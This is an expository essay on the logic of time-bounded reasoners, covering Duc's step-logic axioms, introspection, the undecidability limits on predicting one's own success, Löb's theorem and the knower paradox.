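Ordinary defaults can fail in another way, even when the premise is true. Birds typically fly, so someone who hears that Tweety is a bird may assume that Tweety can fly, but she is wrong if Tweety is a penguin. Denecker, Marek and Truszczyński argue in *Reiter's Default Logic Is a Logic of Autoepistemic Reasoning* that logicians have confused defaults with statements of the "I would know" kind. In their view, a well-known theory of defaults by the computer scientist Raymond Reiter formalizes the "I would know" kind.

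### Running out of time

Suppose now that a reasoner can't derive α within x units of time. It seems able to find this out by trying. It starts a clock, works on α by its best method, and stops after x units. If it had been able to derive α reliably in that time, it would have done so. It then spends one more unit noticing that it failed. This suggests a negative counterpart to the one-step axiom of the previous section:

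¬K^x α → K^(x+1) ¬K^x α

Duc adopts no such axiom. He expects only rules for special cases, and the example of 8,633 shows one problem with a general rule. Suppose the reasoner has time for 15 divisions. It needs 24, so at the start the statement "I cannot settle this within 15 divisions" is true. It divides by the primes from 2 to 47 and runs out of time without an answer. But now only nine divisions remain, by the primes from 53 to 89, so the reasoner could settle the question within another 15. The statement it set out to verify has become false, so the reasoner can't know it.

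| Divisions done | Last prime tried | Divisions still needed | "I cannot settle this within 15 divisions" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 24 | True |
| 8 | 19 | 16 | True |
| 9 | 23 | 15 | False |
| 15 | 47 | 9 | False |

The statement becomes false at the ninth division, well before the deadline. By the tenth division, the reasoner can tell that it is false, because it knows that 25 divisions are always enough.

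A positive claim such as "I can derive α within 15 steps" stays true while the reasoner works on α, provided it remembers what it has done, because the work leaves it at least as close to α as before. The same work can make "I can't derive α within 15 steps" false by bringing the reasoner within 15 steps of α.

The axiom also fails if the reasoner erases its work. Suppose the reasoner wipes its scratchpad at the deadline and keeps only a note that it failed within 15 divisions. Since it always tries the primes in order, it can infer from the note that no prime up to 47 divides 8,633. Knowing that it couldn't finish in time has therefore shortened the task, because it can resume at 53.

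A much shorter deadline creates a different problem. Suppose the reasoner stops after five divisions, having tried 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11. It still needs 19 more, so "I cannot settle this within five divisions" remains true. But the reasoner has no good reason to believe it, because the statement is about the *next* five divisions, and the reasoner has learned only that none of the first five primes divides 8,633. For all the reasoner knows, 13 will divide the number exactly and settle the question in one step.

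Tying the claim to a specific time avoids both difficulties. "Starting from nothing at noon, I could not have settled this within 15 divisions" stays true whatever the reasoner does later, and the reasoner can establish it by trying 15 divisions and failing to settle the question. In an earlier paper, *A Preliminary Excursion into Step-Logics*, Drapkin and Perlis prove a general result of this kind for a very simple reasoner that derives only the tautologies of propositional logic. It starts with no axioms and gains longer ones over time, so it has only finitely many conclusions at any step. For every sentence α and every step i, their theory proves either that the reasoner has derived α by step i or that it has not. Only an outside observer can give these proofs, though, because the reasoner cannot describe itself.

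Knowing that it failed to finish a task by a certain time may help a reasoner choose better next time, but that knowledge comes too late to help it decide whether to start. To rule out success beforehand, the reasoner needs a lower bound on running time, which is a proof that the task requires at least a certain amount of work. Duc gives the example of encryption, where the sender relies on an eavesdropper being unable to work out the message in any reasonable time, even though the message follows from information the eavesdropper has.

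### When looking changes the answer

Duc's own objection to a general axiom, in *Axioms for dynamic-epistemic logic*, is that a step of reasoning may supply the knowledge that the reasoner lacked. This objection doesn't depend on deadlines. Sometimes introspection alone can supply the knowledge. Let α be the statement "I have checked whether I know the French word for owl". Before a woman checks, she doesn't know α, because it is false. Once she has checked, α is true and she knows it, so she can't finish the check knowing that she doesn't know α.

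Introspection can also remove knowledge, as it did with "I have never examined my own knowledge". Fervari and Velázquez-Quesada's *Dynamic Epistemic Logics of Introspection* gives another example, "p is true, but I don't know that I know it", which becomes false when the reasoner introspects on it. Such sentences are unusual, and introspection changes nothing for most everyday facts, but an axiom has to hold for every α, so a few exceptions refute it.

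### Never being able to derive it

In some cases a reasoner can establish that it will never derive α. If it divides a number between 100 and 10,000 by each of the 25 primes below 100 and finds no factor, the number is prime, and no correct reasoning will ever show that it is composite. Propositional logic also allows an exhaustive check. A problem with k basic statements has 2^k combinations of true and false. If the reasoner's premises are all true in some combination where α is false, α doesn't follow from them.

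Predicate logic, which adds "all" and "some", has no such finite check. A systematic search will find a proof of α if there is one, but if there isn't, the search may never end. A reasoner that has searched for a year without finding a proof can't tell whether it would find one the next day. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every sentence of predicate logic, whether it has a proof. This result is closely related to the proof that no program can predict, for every program, whether it will halt. Drapkin and Perlis similarly note that a reasoner can compute whether it has derived α by a given step, but that in predicate logic no procedure can always determine whether it will *ever* derive α.

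*Negative Introspection Is Mysterious* turns this limit into an argument that negative introspection can't be algorithmic:

1. Take a logic in which no procedure can decide which sentences are theorems, and imagine a reasoner that believes all its theorems and nothing else.
2. Suppose that this reasoner has both kinds of introspection. Whenever it believes a sentence it can report this, and whenever it doesn't, it can report that too.
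3. Let a machine produce the sentences of the language one after another, and ask the reasoner about each.
4. Each "yes" identifies a theorem, and each "no" identifies a sentence that isn't a theorem.
5. If the reasoner produced its answers by an algorithm, this would be a procedure for deciding which sentences are theorems. There is no such procedure, so its introspection isn't algorithmic.

Negative introspection causes the difficulty, since a machine can supply the "yes" answers by listing theorems one by one. The same paper draws a parallel with the theory of provability. If a formal system with enough arithmetic can prove α, it can also prove that α is provable, because it can check the proof. To have negative introspection, it would also need to prove that an unprovable sentence is unprovable. But an inconsistent system proves every sentence, so a proof that even one sentence is unprovable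 would also prove the system consistent. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out such a proof in any consistent system of this kind. A reasoner whose conclusions were exactly the theorems of such a system could therefore never derive "I will never derive α" for any α. It could assume its own consistency, but it would then be reasoning in a stronger system, to which the theorem also applies.

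*Negative Introspection Is Mysterious* concludes that negative introspection is "unacceptable across the board" and probably not a human capacity. That goes too far. The paper's imagined reasoner implicitly believes every theorem, including those it has never derived. The paper allows that a finite database can correctly report that it has no entry for a query. The rule that Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis use is also an algorithm, and it works because it checks only which sentences the reasoner had at the previous step. So the argument works against a reasoner that claims to know everything it could *never* work out, but it doesn't apply to the woman with no older brother.

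### How hard ideal autoepistemic reasoning is

Moore's logic describes an ideal reasoner, so "I don't believe P" means that P doesn't follow from the reasoner's beliefs. *Knowledge Representation and Natural-Language Semantics* (Moore, Croft and colleagues, 1985) uses LP to mean "I believe P", and LP is true of a set of beliefs exactly when P belongs to the set. The older-brother rule becomes P → LP, or "if I have an older brother, then I believe that I have one".

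The ideal reasoner needs a set of beliefs that consists of everything that follows from its premises combined with a correct account of what it does and does not believe. Logicians call such a set a stable expansion. With the older-brother rule as its only premise, the reasoner has exactly one stable expansion, in which it believes that it has no older brother. With the premise "I have an older brother if and only if I believe that I do", it has two, one in which it believes that it has an older brother and one in which it believes that it does not. With only the premise "I believe that it will rain", it has no stable expansion, because the premise gives it no grounds for believing that it will rain.

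Gottlob's *Complexity Results for Nonmonotonic Logics* (1992) shows how hard it is to work out what such a reasoner would believe. For propositional logic, deciding whether a sentence belongs to at least one stable expansion is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a classification of problems by difficulty. Researchers generally expect problems at this level to be harder than testing whether a propositional formula can be true, which itself has no known fast method. Roughly, the reasoner has to guess which statements about its own beliefs are true, then check the guess by working out what does and doesn't follow from it. Checking a single guess is as hard as ordinary propositional reasoning, and if the premises mention 30 different statements of the form "I believe P", there are 2^30 possible guesses, or more than a billion. For predicate logic, no procedure solves the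 problem in general.

The reasoner in step logic avoids nearly all of this work by checking only the beliefs it had one step earlier. As a result, it will sometimes conclude that it has no brother when its beliefs imply that it has one.

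## Why is it harder to know in advance that one can work something out in time?

Duc's axiom of positive introspection guarantees only that, one unit of time after finishing a derivation of α, a reasoner can find out that it is able to derive α, which is too late to help it plan. If the derivation takes 500 units, an advance estimate would have the form K^m K^500 α for some m well below 500, and the axiom doesn't guarantee that.

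Once the reasoner has stored its result, the claim about its ability becomes trivial. A reasoner that remembers that 8,633 is composite has K^0 α, and therefore also K^1 α, K^24 α and K^1000 α. It would have all of these even if it had copied the fact from a book, so what it can answer at once is a measure of its memory rather than of how fast it tests numbers. Given 8,639, which is 53 × 163, it has to start again from 2 and needs 16 divisions.

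### If the estimate were always cheap

Suppose we try to improve the axiom by replacing x + 1 with a fixed number c:

K^x α → K^c K^x α

A reasoner of this kind could always establish within c units that it can derive α, even if the derivation takes ten million. Duc does not propose such an axiom, and an argument in his notation shows why it would be a mistake.

The argument needs two further assumptions. One is that the reasoner accepts that whatever it can derive is true, so it has every statement of the form "if I can derive α within x units, then α" ready for use. The other is that a single inference, from two statements the reasoner has to a third, costs d units. It then goes as follows:

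1. Suppose that the reasoner can derive α within x units, so K^x α holds.
2. By the new axiom, it can establish K^x α within c units.
3. It already accepts that if K^x α, then α.
4. One application of modus ponens, costing d units, gives it α. So K^(c+d) α holds.

The time limit no longer depends on x. If c is 3 and d is 1, the reasoner can derive within four units everything that it can derive at all. It could show in four units, instead of 24, that 8,633 is composite. It could also derive in four units a theorem that would otherwise have taken it a century, or one too long to read in that time.

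The axiom still fails if we let c grow with the length of α, although the reasoner would then have time to read the sentence. Suppose c is a polynomial in the length of α and the reasoner knows only logic. Under Duc's basic logic, it can eventually derive every tautology of propositional logic, so with the axiom it could derive each one in polynomial time. It could also recognise any sentence that isn't a tautology, because the time limit would pass without a proof. This would give it a polynomial-time test for tautologies, which exists only if P = NP.

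Smaller savings lead to the same result. Suppose that establishing the ability to derive a statement always took half as long as the derivation, rounded up, and that an inference took one unit of time. A statement that takes 500 units to derive would then take 251, with 250 to establish the ability and one for the inference. But if the reasoner can derive the statement within 251 units, applying the rule again reduces the time to 127, then to 65, 34, 18, 10, 6, 4 and finally 3.

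The same reasoning works for a single statement, without a general axiom about quick estimates. Let x be the smallest number for which K^x α is true. Suppose the reasoner could establish within m units that it can derive α within some time limit, however long. One more inference, taking d units, would then give it α within m + d units. Since it can't derive α in fewer than x units, m must be at least x − d. If an inference takes as long as a division, the reasoner can't know that it is able to show 8,633 is composite until it has done the equivalent of 23 divisions. Duc's axiom allows it 25. The time his axiom allows for introspection is therefore close to the minimum possible, at least for a reasoner that trusts its own derivations.

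### What the argument assumes

None of this is a theorem of Duc's basic logic, which leaves out every premise about speed:

| Premise | Status in Duc's logic |
|---|---|
| The reasoner can establish any ability to derive something within c units | Absent. Even the one-step axiom is an optional addition |
| What the reasoner can derive is true | An optional addition, the truth axiom |
| The reasoner has that principle ready for use | Not guaranteed. With the truth axiom added, the reasoner can derive the principle in *some* finite time |
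| One inference costs d units | Absent. The reasoner can combine two premises in some finite time |

If we add only the fixed-cost axiom and the truth axiom, we can conclude that the reasoner can derive α in some finite time, which we assumed at the start.

Still, the assumption that one inference takes a fixed amount of effort is modest. Logicians who study proof lengths have an exact version of it. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, measures a proof by the number of characters needed to write it. Given a proof of "p implies q" and a proof of p, there is a proof of q whose length is at most the sum of their lengths plus a constant that is the same for all p and q.

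Proof theory also has a counterpart to introspection, a proof of the statement "φ has a proof of length ℓ". Critch assumed in later work that such a proof need be no longer than a fixed multiple of ℓ. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) proves instead that its length need be at most a polynomial in ℓ. Both limits grow with ℓ, as x + 1 grows with x, but they are upper limits, so shorter proofs may exist in some cases. They also don't show that a reasoner could find such a proof in time.

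For a reasoner, d also has to include the decision to use this method. When someone asks it about α, it must think to ask itself "could I derive α?" and to treat a "yes" as settling the question. A designer could make this a habit. The reasoner wouldn't need to know the right value of x, because it could ask whether it can derive α within a trillion units, which is true whenever it can derive α within a smaller limit.

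The premise about truth is easier to doubt. A juror may know that within an hour the defence lawyer will have convinced him that her client is innocent, and yet not believe it now, because he knows that she could convince him of anything. He can predict his future belief without acquiring it. Duc uses "knowledge" and "belief" interchangeably, which is why the truth axiom is optional. But K^n α requires the reasoner to derive α *reliably*, and the juror's method is hopeless in that respect. A reasoner that does have a reliable method, and knows that it does, has no good reason to hold back from α once it knows that the method will deliver it. (In languages where a sentence can refer to itself, Löb's theorem limits how far a formal system can prove its own conclusions true.)

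In a more common case, an exam question begins "Prove that ...", and the student sees at once that it's the kind of thing she can prove in ten minutes. She also knows that the statement is true, because examiners rarely ask for proofs of falsehoods. In Duc's broad sense of "derive", which includes asking an expert, she had the answer "yes" as soon as she read the question, and she lacks only the proof. Her early estimate is consistent with the collapse argument, which applies only to the answer. The argument places no limit on how early someone can know that she will find a proof, a route or a winning line of play, once she knows that there is one.

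The difficulty remains even if the student only wants to be fairly confident. If she trusts her own derivations, she can't be more confident that she will derive α than she is that α is true, because she takes whatever she derives to be true. Suppose the chess player with two minutes on the clock thinks there is a 30% chance that the sacrifice wins. However well she calculates, she should put her chance of proving within two minutes that it wins at 30% or less.

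### Finding out whether

She can be far more confident that two minutes will be enough to find out *whether* the sacrifice wins. She might put that at 95% because the position has few pieces left and she has analysed hundreds like it. She is estimating how likely she is to decide the question (W^n α), and she can do so without favouring either answer.

The reasoner with 8,633 can even be certain. It knows before the first division that 25 divisions will settle whether the number is composite, provided that it has already worked out this limit, which it needs to do only once for all the numbers below 10,000. The neighbouring number 8,641, which is prime, shows how little the estimate reveals:

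| | 8,633 | 8,641 |
|---|---|---|
| Can the reasoner decide within 25 divisions whether it is composite? | Yes | Yes |
| Can the reasoner derive "composite" within 25 divisions? | Yes | No |
| When does it know that it can decide? | Before the first division | Before the first division |
| When does it know the answer? | After the 24th division | After the 25th division |

Before dividing, the reasoner knows that it can decide within 25 divisions whether each number is composite. It can therefore derive "composite" within 25 divisions exactly when the number is composite. But it can't yet know that it can do so for 8,633, because it has the same information about its abilities for 8,641, which is prime. Asking in advance whether it can derive α in time thus amounts to asking whether α is true.

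The collapse argument fails for deciding. If the reasoner establishes W^25 α within three units, it still can't infer α, because W^25 α would also be true if α were false. It can infer only that α is either true or false, which it already knew.

Modus ponens, which the collapse argument relies on, also has no counterpart for this kind of knowledge. *Knowing Whether* (2013) shows that someone can know whether A, and know whether A implies B, without knowing whether B. For example, a reasoner that knows 8,633 is odd knows whether 8,633 is even. It also knows whether the sentence "if 8,633 is even, then every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes" is true, because classical logic counts a conditional with a false first half as true. But it still can't tell from this whether every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, which mathematicians have been trying to settle since the eighteenth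 century.

But an estimate of deciding can reveal the answer if its time limit is too tight. With this method, a prime number below 10,000 always takes all 25 divisions, and only a composite number can take fewer. So if someone assured the reasoner that it could decide about 8,633 within 24 divisions, it could conclude that the number is composite. The reasoner could not have established W^24 α for itself much before it found the factor, for the same reason that it could not have established K^24 α.

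A limit is safe to know in advance only if the reasoner could reach either answer within it. Limits that depend only on a problem's size meet this condition because they hold for every problem of that size, whatever its answer. They can therefore be higher than a particular problem requires. For example, 8,634 is even, so one division is enough, but the limit for a number of its size is 25 divisions.

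### Predicting what someone else can work out

Duc suggests that the advance estimate is available when one reasoner thinks about another. Suppose that agent k knows which sentences agent i has as premises, and wonders whether i can derive α from them. One way for i to find out is to check every combination of true and false for the basic statements in α. Agent k can estimate how long this takes from the lengths of the sentences and the speed of i. According to Duc, k "does not have to actually derive" α, since working out the complexity of the problem is enough, and takes little time. He therefore proposes that if α follows from the premises by propositional logic, then

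K_k^s K_i^t α

where t is the time that i needs and s is "some fairly small number". In words, k can establish within s units that i is able to derive α within t.

This is open to the collapse argument. If k trusts what i derives, k can add one inference and conclude after s + d units that α is true. If t is a million and s is ten, k would learn the answer almost at once by reasoning about how long i would take to find it. Two such agents could each obtain every consequence of their premises by reasoning about the other.

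The mistake is in the condition "if α follows from the premises". Duc, who sets up the example, may assume that α follows, but k doesn't know it. k uses the lengths of the sentences to calculate how long i needs to check whether α follows. Another sentence of the same length, with the same number of basic statements, gets the same estimate even if it doesn't follow. If k answered "yes, i can derive it" based on the estimate, it would give the same answer for both sentences and be wrong about the one that doesn't follow. So k has no reliable way to establish K_i^t α, and Duc's own definition of knowledge requires one.

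A small change repairs the principle: k can establish within s units that i can decide within t units *whether* α follows from the premises. Suppose a delivery agent has six stops to make before noon and can check one order of stops per second. There are 720 possible orders, so its dispatcher knows immediately that the agent will find out within twelve minutes whether any of them works. He doesn't know that one does, so he has to wait before promising the customers their parcels.

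Logicians have long had models for situations like the dispatcher's. *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (2015) works through one with two agents, each of whom knows whether a different fact holds. In every state of the model, each agent knows that the other knows whether the other's fact holds, but still doesn't know whether it does.

Duc's stronger principle does hold when k already has the answer from somewhere else. For example, a teacher who already has the solution to a problem can estimate that her students will derive it in a quarter of an hour. A reasoner that asks about its own abilities usually doesn't have the solution, since it wouldn't be asking if it did.

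### Choosing a procedure

So far the reasoner has had only one method. A reasoner with several methods can know that one of them would solve the problem in time, but still be unable to solve it in time because it doesn't know which one to use.

*Beyond knowing that* (Wang 2016) traces the underlying distinction to Hintikka. A detective may know that someone murdered the victim without knowing who did. If M(x) means that x is the murderer, knowing that someone did it is K∃x M(x) and knowing who did it is ∃x K M(x), with the two operators in the opposite order. Similarly, a reasoner may know that some procedure settles α within n units without knowing which procedure does.

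Choosing a fast procedure can take as much work as solving the problem, and trial division is an extreme case. Any composite number below 10,000 can be shown to be composite in one step, by dividing it by one of its prime factors first. The reasoner knows this in general but can't use it. To choose 89 for 8,633 deliberately, it would have to know that 89 is a factor, and then it would already know that 8,633 is composite.

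Choosing a method usually takes less time than this, but the time still matters. Suppose a reasoner has ten methods for a problem and knows that exactly one of them will settle it within five minutes, but not which. If it gives each method five minutes in turn, it is sure to finish within 50. With a deadline of 20 minutes, it can try only four. If it has no reason to prefer any method, its chance of success is 40%, even though one of its methods would work in five minutes. Under Duc's definition, it can decide the question within 50 minutes but not within 20. A reasoner that learned to recognise which method suits which problem could cut the 50 minutes to little more than five, including the time it spends choosing.

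Knowing that one can reliably work something out in time requires more than an estimate of how long it will take. *Why explicit knowledge is not enough* also requires the reasoner to choose its procedure without relying on chance. Read literally, that requirement is too strict. The Miller–Rabin test, which computer programs commonly use to check whether a large number is prime, uses randomly chosen numbers. Each round has at most a one in four chance of missing a composite number, so after 20 rounds the chance of a miss is below one in a trillion. A person doing the same check by hand would be far more likely to make a mistake. It makes more sense to require a high rate of success on the problems the reasoner might face, and to let the reasoner use chance to achieve it.

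A single fast success is very weak evidence about that rate. On a question with two possible answers, a reasoner can toss a coin and be right half the time, almost instantly. Some guesses do much better. Of the 9,998 whole numbers from 2 to 9,999, all but 1,229 are composite, so a program that always answers "composite" without doing any arithmetic is right about 88% of the time. It is right about 8,633, for example, and takes 24 fewer steps than trial division.

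This program fails only on primes, so more successes on composite numbers won't reveal its flaw. To establish that a reasoner can reliably show that a number is composite, we therefore have to test it on primes too, and check that it doesn't call them composite. A reasoner that wants to learn about its own abilities from its record has to do the same, because if it remembers only the problems where the answer was "yes", it can't distinguish a good method from a habit of saying "yes".

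## Could any general method predict whether one will finish in time?

The reasoner that tests 8,633 knows in advance that 25 divisions will be enough, because someone has worked out how trial division behaves on numbers below 10,000. A reasoner with a different method needs different mathematics. No general predictor can replace this case-by-case work, because a short proof shows that no program can quickly work out, for every method, problem and deadline, whether the method will succeed in time.

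### A program that defies its forecast

A program accepts an input if it stops with the answer "yes". Suppose a predictor takes the text of a program, an input and a number t. It answers "yes" if the program accepts the input within t steps, and "no" if the program stops with "no" or is still running after t steps.

A simple predictor runs the program for t steps and reports whether it finished. Its answer comes only at the deadline, which is too late for planning. A useful predictor would have to answer well before then, for instance within t/2 steps.

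Suppose someone claims to have written one. We can use it as a part of another program, which we can call Contrary:

1. Contrary receives the text of some program.
2. It runs the predictor on this question: if that program received its own text as input, would it accept within 1,000,000 steps?
3. If the predictor answers "yes", Contrary stops with "no". If the predictor answers "no", Contrary stops with "yes".

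Now we give Contrary its own text. The predictor takes 500,000 steps. Copying the text and reversing the answer adds, say, 10,000 more, so Contrary stops at step 510,000.

| Predictor's answer about Contrary | What Contrary does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes, it accepts within 1,000,000 steps" | Stops with "no" at step 510,000 | The predictor is wrong, because Contrary never accepts |
| "No, it doesn't" | Stops with "yes" at step 510,000 | The predictor is wrong, because Contrary accepts with 490,000 steps to spare |

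The predictor could avoid the mistake only by taking longer. If it needed 995,000 steps for this question, Contrary would stop at step 1,005,000, and "no" would be correct. So the predictor can beat the deadline by at most the 10,000 steps that Contrary adds. The collapse argument in the previous section gave a similar limit, since an estimate could come before the answer by at most the time one inference takes. Unlike that argument, this one doesn't require the reasoner to trust its own derivations.

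This argument also applies to estimates that one can *decide* a question, which escaped the collapse argument because they don't reveal the answer. We can rewrite Contrary so that the predictor's forecast of whether it will finish in time is wrong. If the predictor answers that Contrary will stop within a million steps, Contrary counts to a million before it stops. Otherwise it stops at once.

A person who follows instructions can be in the predictor's position. Suppose we ask a woman to predict whether she will answer "yes" to this request within the next hour, and then to do the opposite of what she predicted. If she does both within the hour, her prediction will be wrong.

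### Longer deadlines, and none

Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns used an argument of this kind in 1965 to prove the time hierarchy theorem, which concerns deadlines that grow with the length of the input. For any reasonable deadline of this kind, some problems can be solved within it but not in substantially less time. For example, some problems can be solved in about n³ steps on inputs of n symbols, but not in n² steps. For an input of 1,000 symbols, that is the difference between a billion steps and a million. One such problem, apart from a small overhead, is deciding whether a program accepts its own text within n³ steps. So there is no general way to get the results of long computations from short ones.

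The difficulty of prediction also depends on how we write the deadline. In binary, 1,000,000 takes only 20 digits, and each further digit doubles the deadline. A predictor that runs the program therefore needs time that grows exponentially with the length of the question. With the deadline in binary, the prediction problem is EXPTIME-complete, which means that a program can solve it in exponential time and that any other problem solvable in exponential time translates quickly into it.

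In chess on boards of any size, with correspondingly more pieces, a program can work out by exhaustive search whether White can force a win from a given position. The search time grows exponentially with the size of the board. Instead of running the search, we could give a fast predictor the program, the position and the search's maximum number of steps, and have it predict whether the program accepts. The number of steps is enormous, but it takes few digits to write down. The same method works for any exponential-time problem, so a polynomial-time predictor would solve all of them in polynomial time, which the time hierarchy theorem rules out. Unlike the earlier results that depended on P differing from NP, this one needs no unproved assumption.

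Kurt Gödel raised a related question in a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, which Aaronson (2011) discusses in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*: does a given mathematical statement have a proof of at most n symbols? A computer can always find out by checking every string of up to n symbols, but there are about 2^n of them, and for n = 1,000 the search would take longer than the stars will last. Gödel saw no obvious way to prove that a much faster method was impossible. If one existed, he wrote, a mathematician could choose a very large n, and if the machine found no proof, there would be no reason to think further about the problem. The mathematician would then learn early that a search was not worth continuing, which a reasoner with a deadline usually cannot. Whether a polynomial-time method exists is now known as the P versus NP question.

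Without a deadline, the predictor must determine whether a program will *ever* stop. This is the halting problem, and a small change to Contrary shows that no program solves it. The changed Contrary loops forever if the predictor forecasts that it will stop, and stops if the predictor forecasts that it won't. The predictor's speed no longer matters, because Contrary can take any amount of time to get the forecast. Turing was the first to prove that no program solves the halting problem, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity*, he obtained the undecidability of predicate logic as a corollary.

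| Deadline in the question | What running the program shows | Is there a fast general method? |
|---|---|---|
| t, written as t tally marks | The answer, after t steps | Yes, because t is no larger than the length of the question |
| t, written in binary | The answer, after t steps | No, because t can be exponential in the length of the question |
| None | The answer only if it is "yes" | No, and there is no slow one either |

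No general method can compute even a very generous upper limit on a program's running time. Suppose a program could compute, for every program and input, a number of steps, however large, within which that program would stop if it was ever going to. We could then run any program for that many steps, and if it was still running, we would know that it would run forever. This would solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

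### What the proof leaves open

The proof requires the predictor to handle Contrary, which a narrower class of programs may exclude. One such class contains only programs in which every loop repeats a fixed number of times written in the program, such as "do this 25 times". We can calculate a limit on the running time of these programs by multiplying and adding the numbers in their text. Contrary isn't in this class because it has to process texts of any length, so it needs loops whose number of repetitions depends on the input. Many useful programs need such loops too, but a reasoner may not need a general predictor if it can predict the few methods it actually uses.

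Contrary is also unusual in that it uses its forecast only to make that forecast false. People and software agents more often use a forecast to decide whether to begin, which creates a different problem. Suppose a student skips every exam question that she predicts she won't finish. Skipping a question makes her prediction true, so she could predict failure on every question without ever being wrong. She needs to know whether she *would* finish a question if she worked on it for the full ten minutes. The answer doesn't depend on her forecast, so neither kind of self-reference interferes.

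Contrary is a quick way to prove that some programs are unpredictable, but many programs that never consult a forecast are unpredictable too. The program that searches through chess positions is one example. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that chess on boards of any size is EXPTIME-complete, so no polynomial-time method can always predict whether the program will accept. It may still be easy to predict when the program will stop, since an exhaustive search has a known maximum length.

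The proof also doesn't establish how often a predictor must fail. For each predictor, it constructs a program that the predictor gets wrong. We could add an exception for that program, but the corrected predictor would be a new program with its own Contrary. Adding useless lines to Contrary also gives infinitely many other programs that the predictor gets wrong. Yet a reasoner may never meet any of these programs, and a predictor that was right about 99.9% of the problems the reasoner did meet would be extremely useful.

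Allowing a third answer also helps. Halpern, Moses and Vardi let their reasoner's algorithm return "?", and a predictor could do the same. It could run a program for t/2 steps, answer "yes" or "no" if the program has stopped by then, and otherwise answer "?". This predictor is quick and never wrong, but it answers "?" about every program that needs more than t/2 steps. So the proof rules out only a general predictor that is quick, is always right *and* never answers "?". A reasoner that needs to make a decision can usually give up one of these three properties.

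### Can a reasoner trust its own proofs?

The collapse argument assumed that the reasoner accepts, for every statement α, that if it can derive α then α is true. A reasoner cannot have even this modest-looking self-confidence if its conclusions are the theorems of a consistent formal system with enough arithmetic.

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. It states that the system can prove "if this system can prove A, then A is true" only for statements A that it can already prove.

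The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself. L states: "if the system can prove L, then A". Gödel's methods make it possible to write such sentences in the language of arithmetic. Suppose that the system can prove □A → A. Then:

1. If the system can prove L, it can also prove that it can prove L, by checking the proof.
2. From L and "the system can prove L", it can derive A, because that is what L states. So if the system can prove L, it can prove A.
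3. The system can carry out this reasoning itself. Combining it with □A → A, it proves that if it can prove L, then A is true.
4. But this conclusion is L. So the system has now proved L.
5. It can therefore prove "the system can prove L", and by step 3 it obtains A.

The first step is positive introspection without a time limit. Here it helps turn self-confidence into a proof of A, whatever A is, though it seemed harmless in a reasoner that only examines its own results. If A is the false statement "0 = 1", □A → A amounts to the claim that the system is consistent, which gives Gödel's second incompleteness theorem as a special case.

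Duc's reasoner makes claims about what it can derive within n units, and a deadline like this does help in one sense. For any particular A and n, the system can prove that if A has a proof of at most n symbols, then A is true, by checking every string of up to that length. If one of them is a proof of A, then the system can prove A, and if none of them is, the "if" part is false. But this check is itself the whole search for a proof, so the system learns nothing early. Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem rules out using one general argument as a shortcut to this trust. Roughly, if a system proves in a single argument that each statement in a series would be true if it had a proof within certain generous length limits, then the system can already prove all but finitely many of those statements.

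### The knower paradox

A similar problem arises for knowledge, without mention of formal proofs. Bolander's *Logical Theories for Agent Introspection* (2003) explains the knower paradox, which goes back to David Kaplan and Richard Montague in 1960. Let S be the sentence "Mr X does not know S".

1. Suppose that Mr X knows S. Nobody can know something false, so S is true. But then Mr X does not know S, which contradicts the supposition. So Mr X does not know S.
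2. This is exactly what S states, so S is true.
3. Mr X can follow this argument as well as anyone. Once he has done so, he has proved S, so he knows it.
4. Steps 1 and 3 contradict each other.

Anyone other than Mr X can know S. The contradiction requires only three assumptions: whatever Mr X knows is true, he can use this principle in his own reasoning, and he knows what he has proved. Montague used the paradox to prove that a formal theory of knowledge with principles like these is inconsistent if its sentences can refer to themselves.

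Bolander finds self-reference by drawing a diagram of all the sentences in a language, with an arrow from each sentence to the sentences it refers to or contains. An arrow leads from "The agent knows that the black block is on the dotted block" to "the black block is on the dotted block", and the path ends there. But S contains "Mr X knows S", which has an arrow back to S, so the path forms a loop. A designer can then remove the sentences on loops, or keep them and weaken the principles of knowledge that apply to them.

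Duc's logic needs no such repair, even though it can include all the principles that cause the trouble. In this logic, K^∃ α means "the reasoner can derive α in some finite time". With the truth axiom added, the reasoner can derive K^∃ α → α for every α, so it accepts its own soundness in the way that Löb's theorem seems to forbid. The logic is still consistent because its sentences cannot refer to themselves. The operator K^∃ attaches to a whole sentence, so a sentence about knowledge is always longer than the sentence it is about, and therefore cannot be about itself. Montague's theorem applies when "knows" is instead a predicate, like "is red", that attaches to the *name* of a sentence, because a sentence can contain its own name.

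*Logics of algorithmic knowledge* proves that a system with the truth axiom and both positive and negative introspection is consistent. We can see why by erasing every knowledge operator. The truth and positive introspection axioms both become "if α, then α", negative introspection becomes "if not α, then not α", and closure becomes an ordinary law of propositional logic. The rules of the logic never lead from such laws to a contradiction.

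This is much less reassuring about reasoners than about the axioms, because erasing the operators treats the reasoner as if it knew exactly what is true, which no reasoner with limited time does. The result also covers negative introspection, which no algorithm can provide for a reasoner that believes all and only the theorems of an undecidable logic. A consistent description may therefore fit nothing that anyone could build. The logic also doesn't protect a reasoner from Contrary, because a program can receive its own text as input even if the logic describing it has no sentence for this.

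Banning self-reference also limits what a reasoner can express. If "knows" is an operator in a simple propositional logic, a reasoner cannot express "some of my beliefs are false" or "Alice knows at least as much about skiing as I do", because these sentences generalise over beliefs. For this reason, Bolander preferred in 2003 to treat "knows" as a predicate. By the time of Muehlhauser's interview with him, *Thomas Bolander on self-reference and agent introspection*, he had come to prefer treating it as an operator. He pointed out that people seem to reason about knowledge in layers too. Children master knowledge about knowledge at about four and the next layer at about seven or eight, and adults rarely go beyond three or four layers.

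### Probabilities instead of proofs

Löb's theorem and the knower paradox concern reasoners that either accept a statement or don't. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a reasoner that assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language, including sentences about its own probabilities, and revises the probabilities each day. Meanwhile, a theorem prover gradually adds to a list of proved sentences. The aim is to reach good probabilities before the proofs are found.

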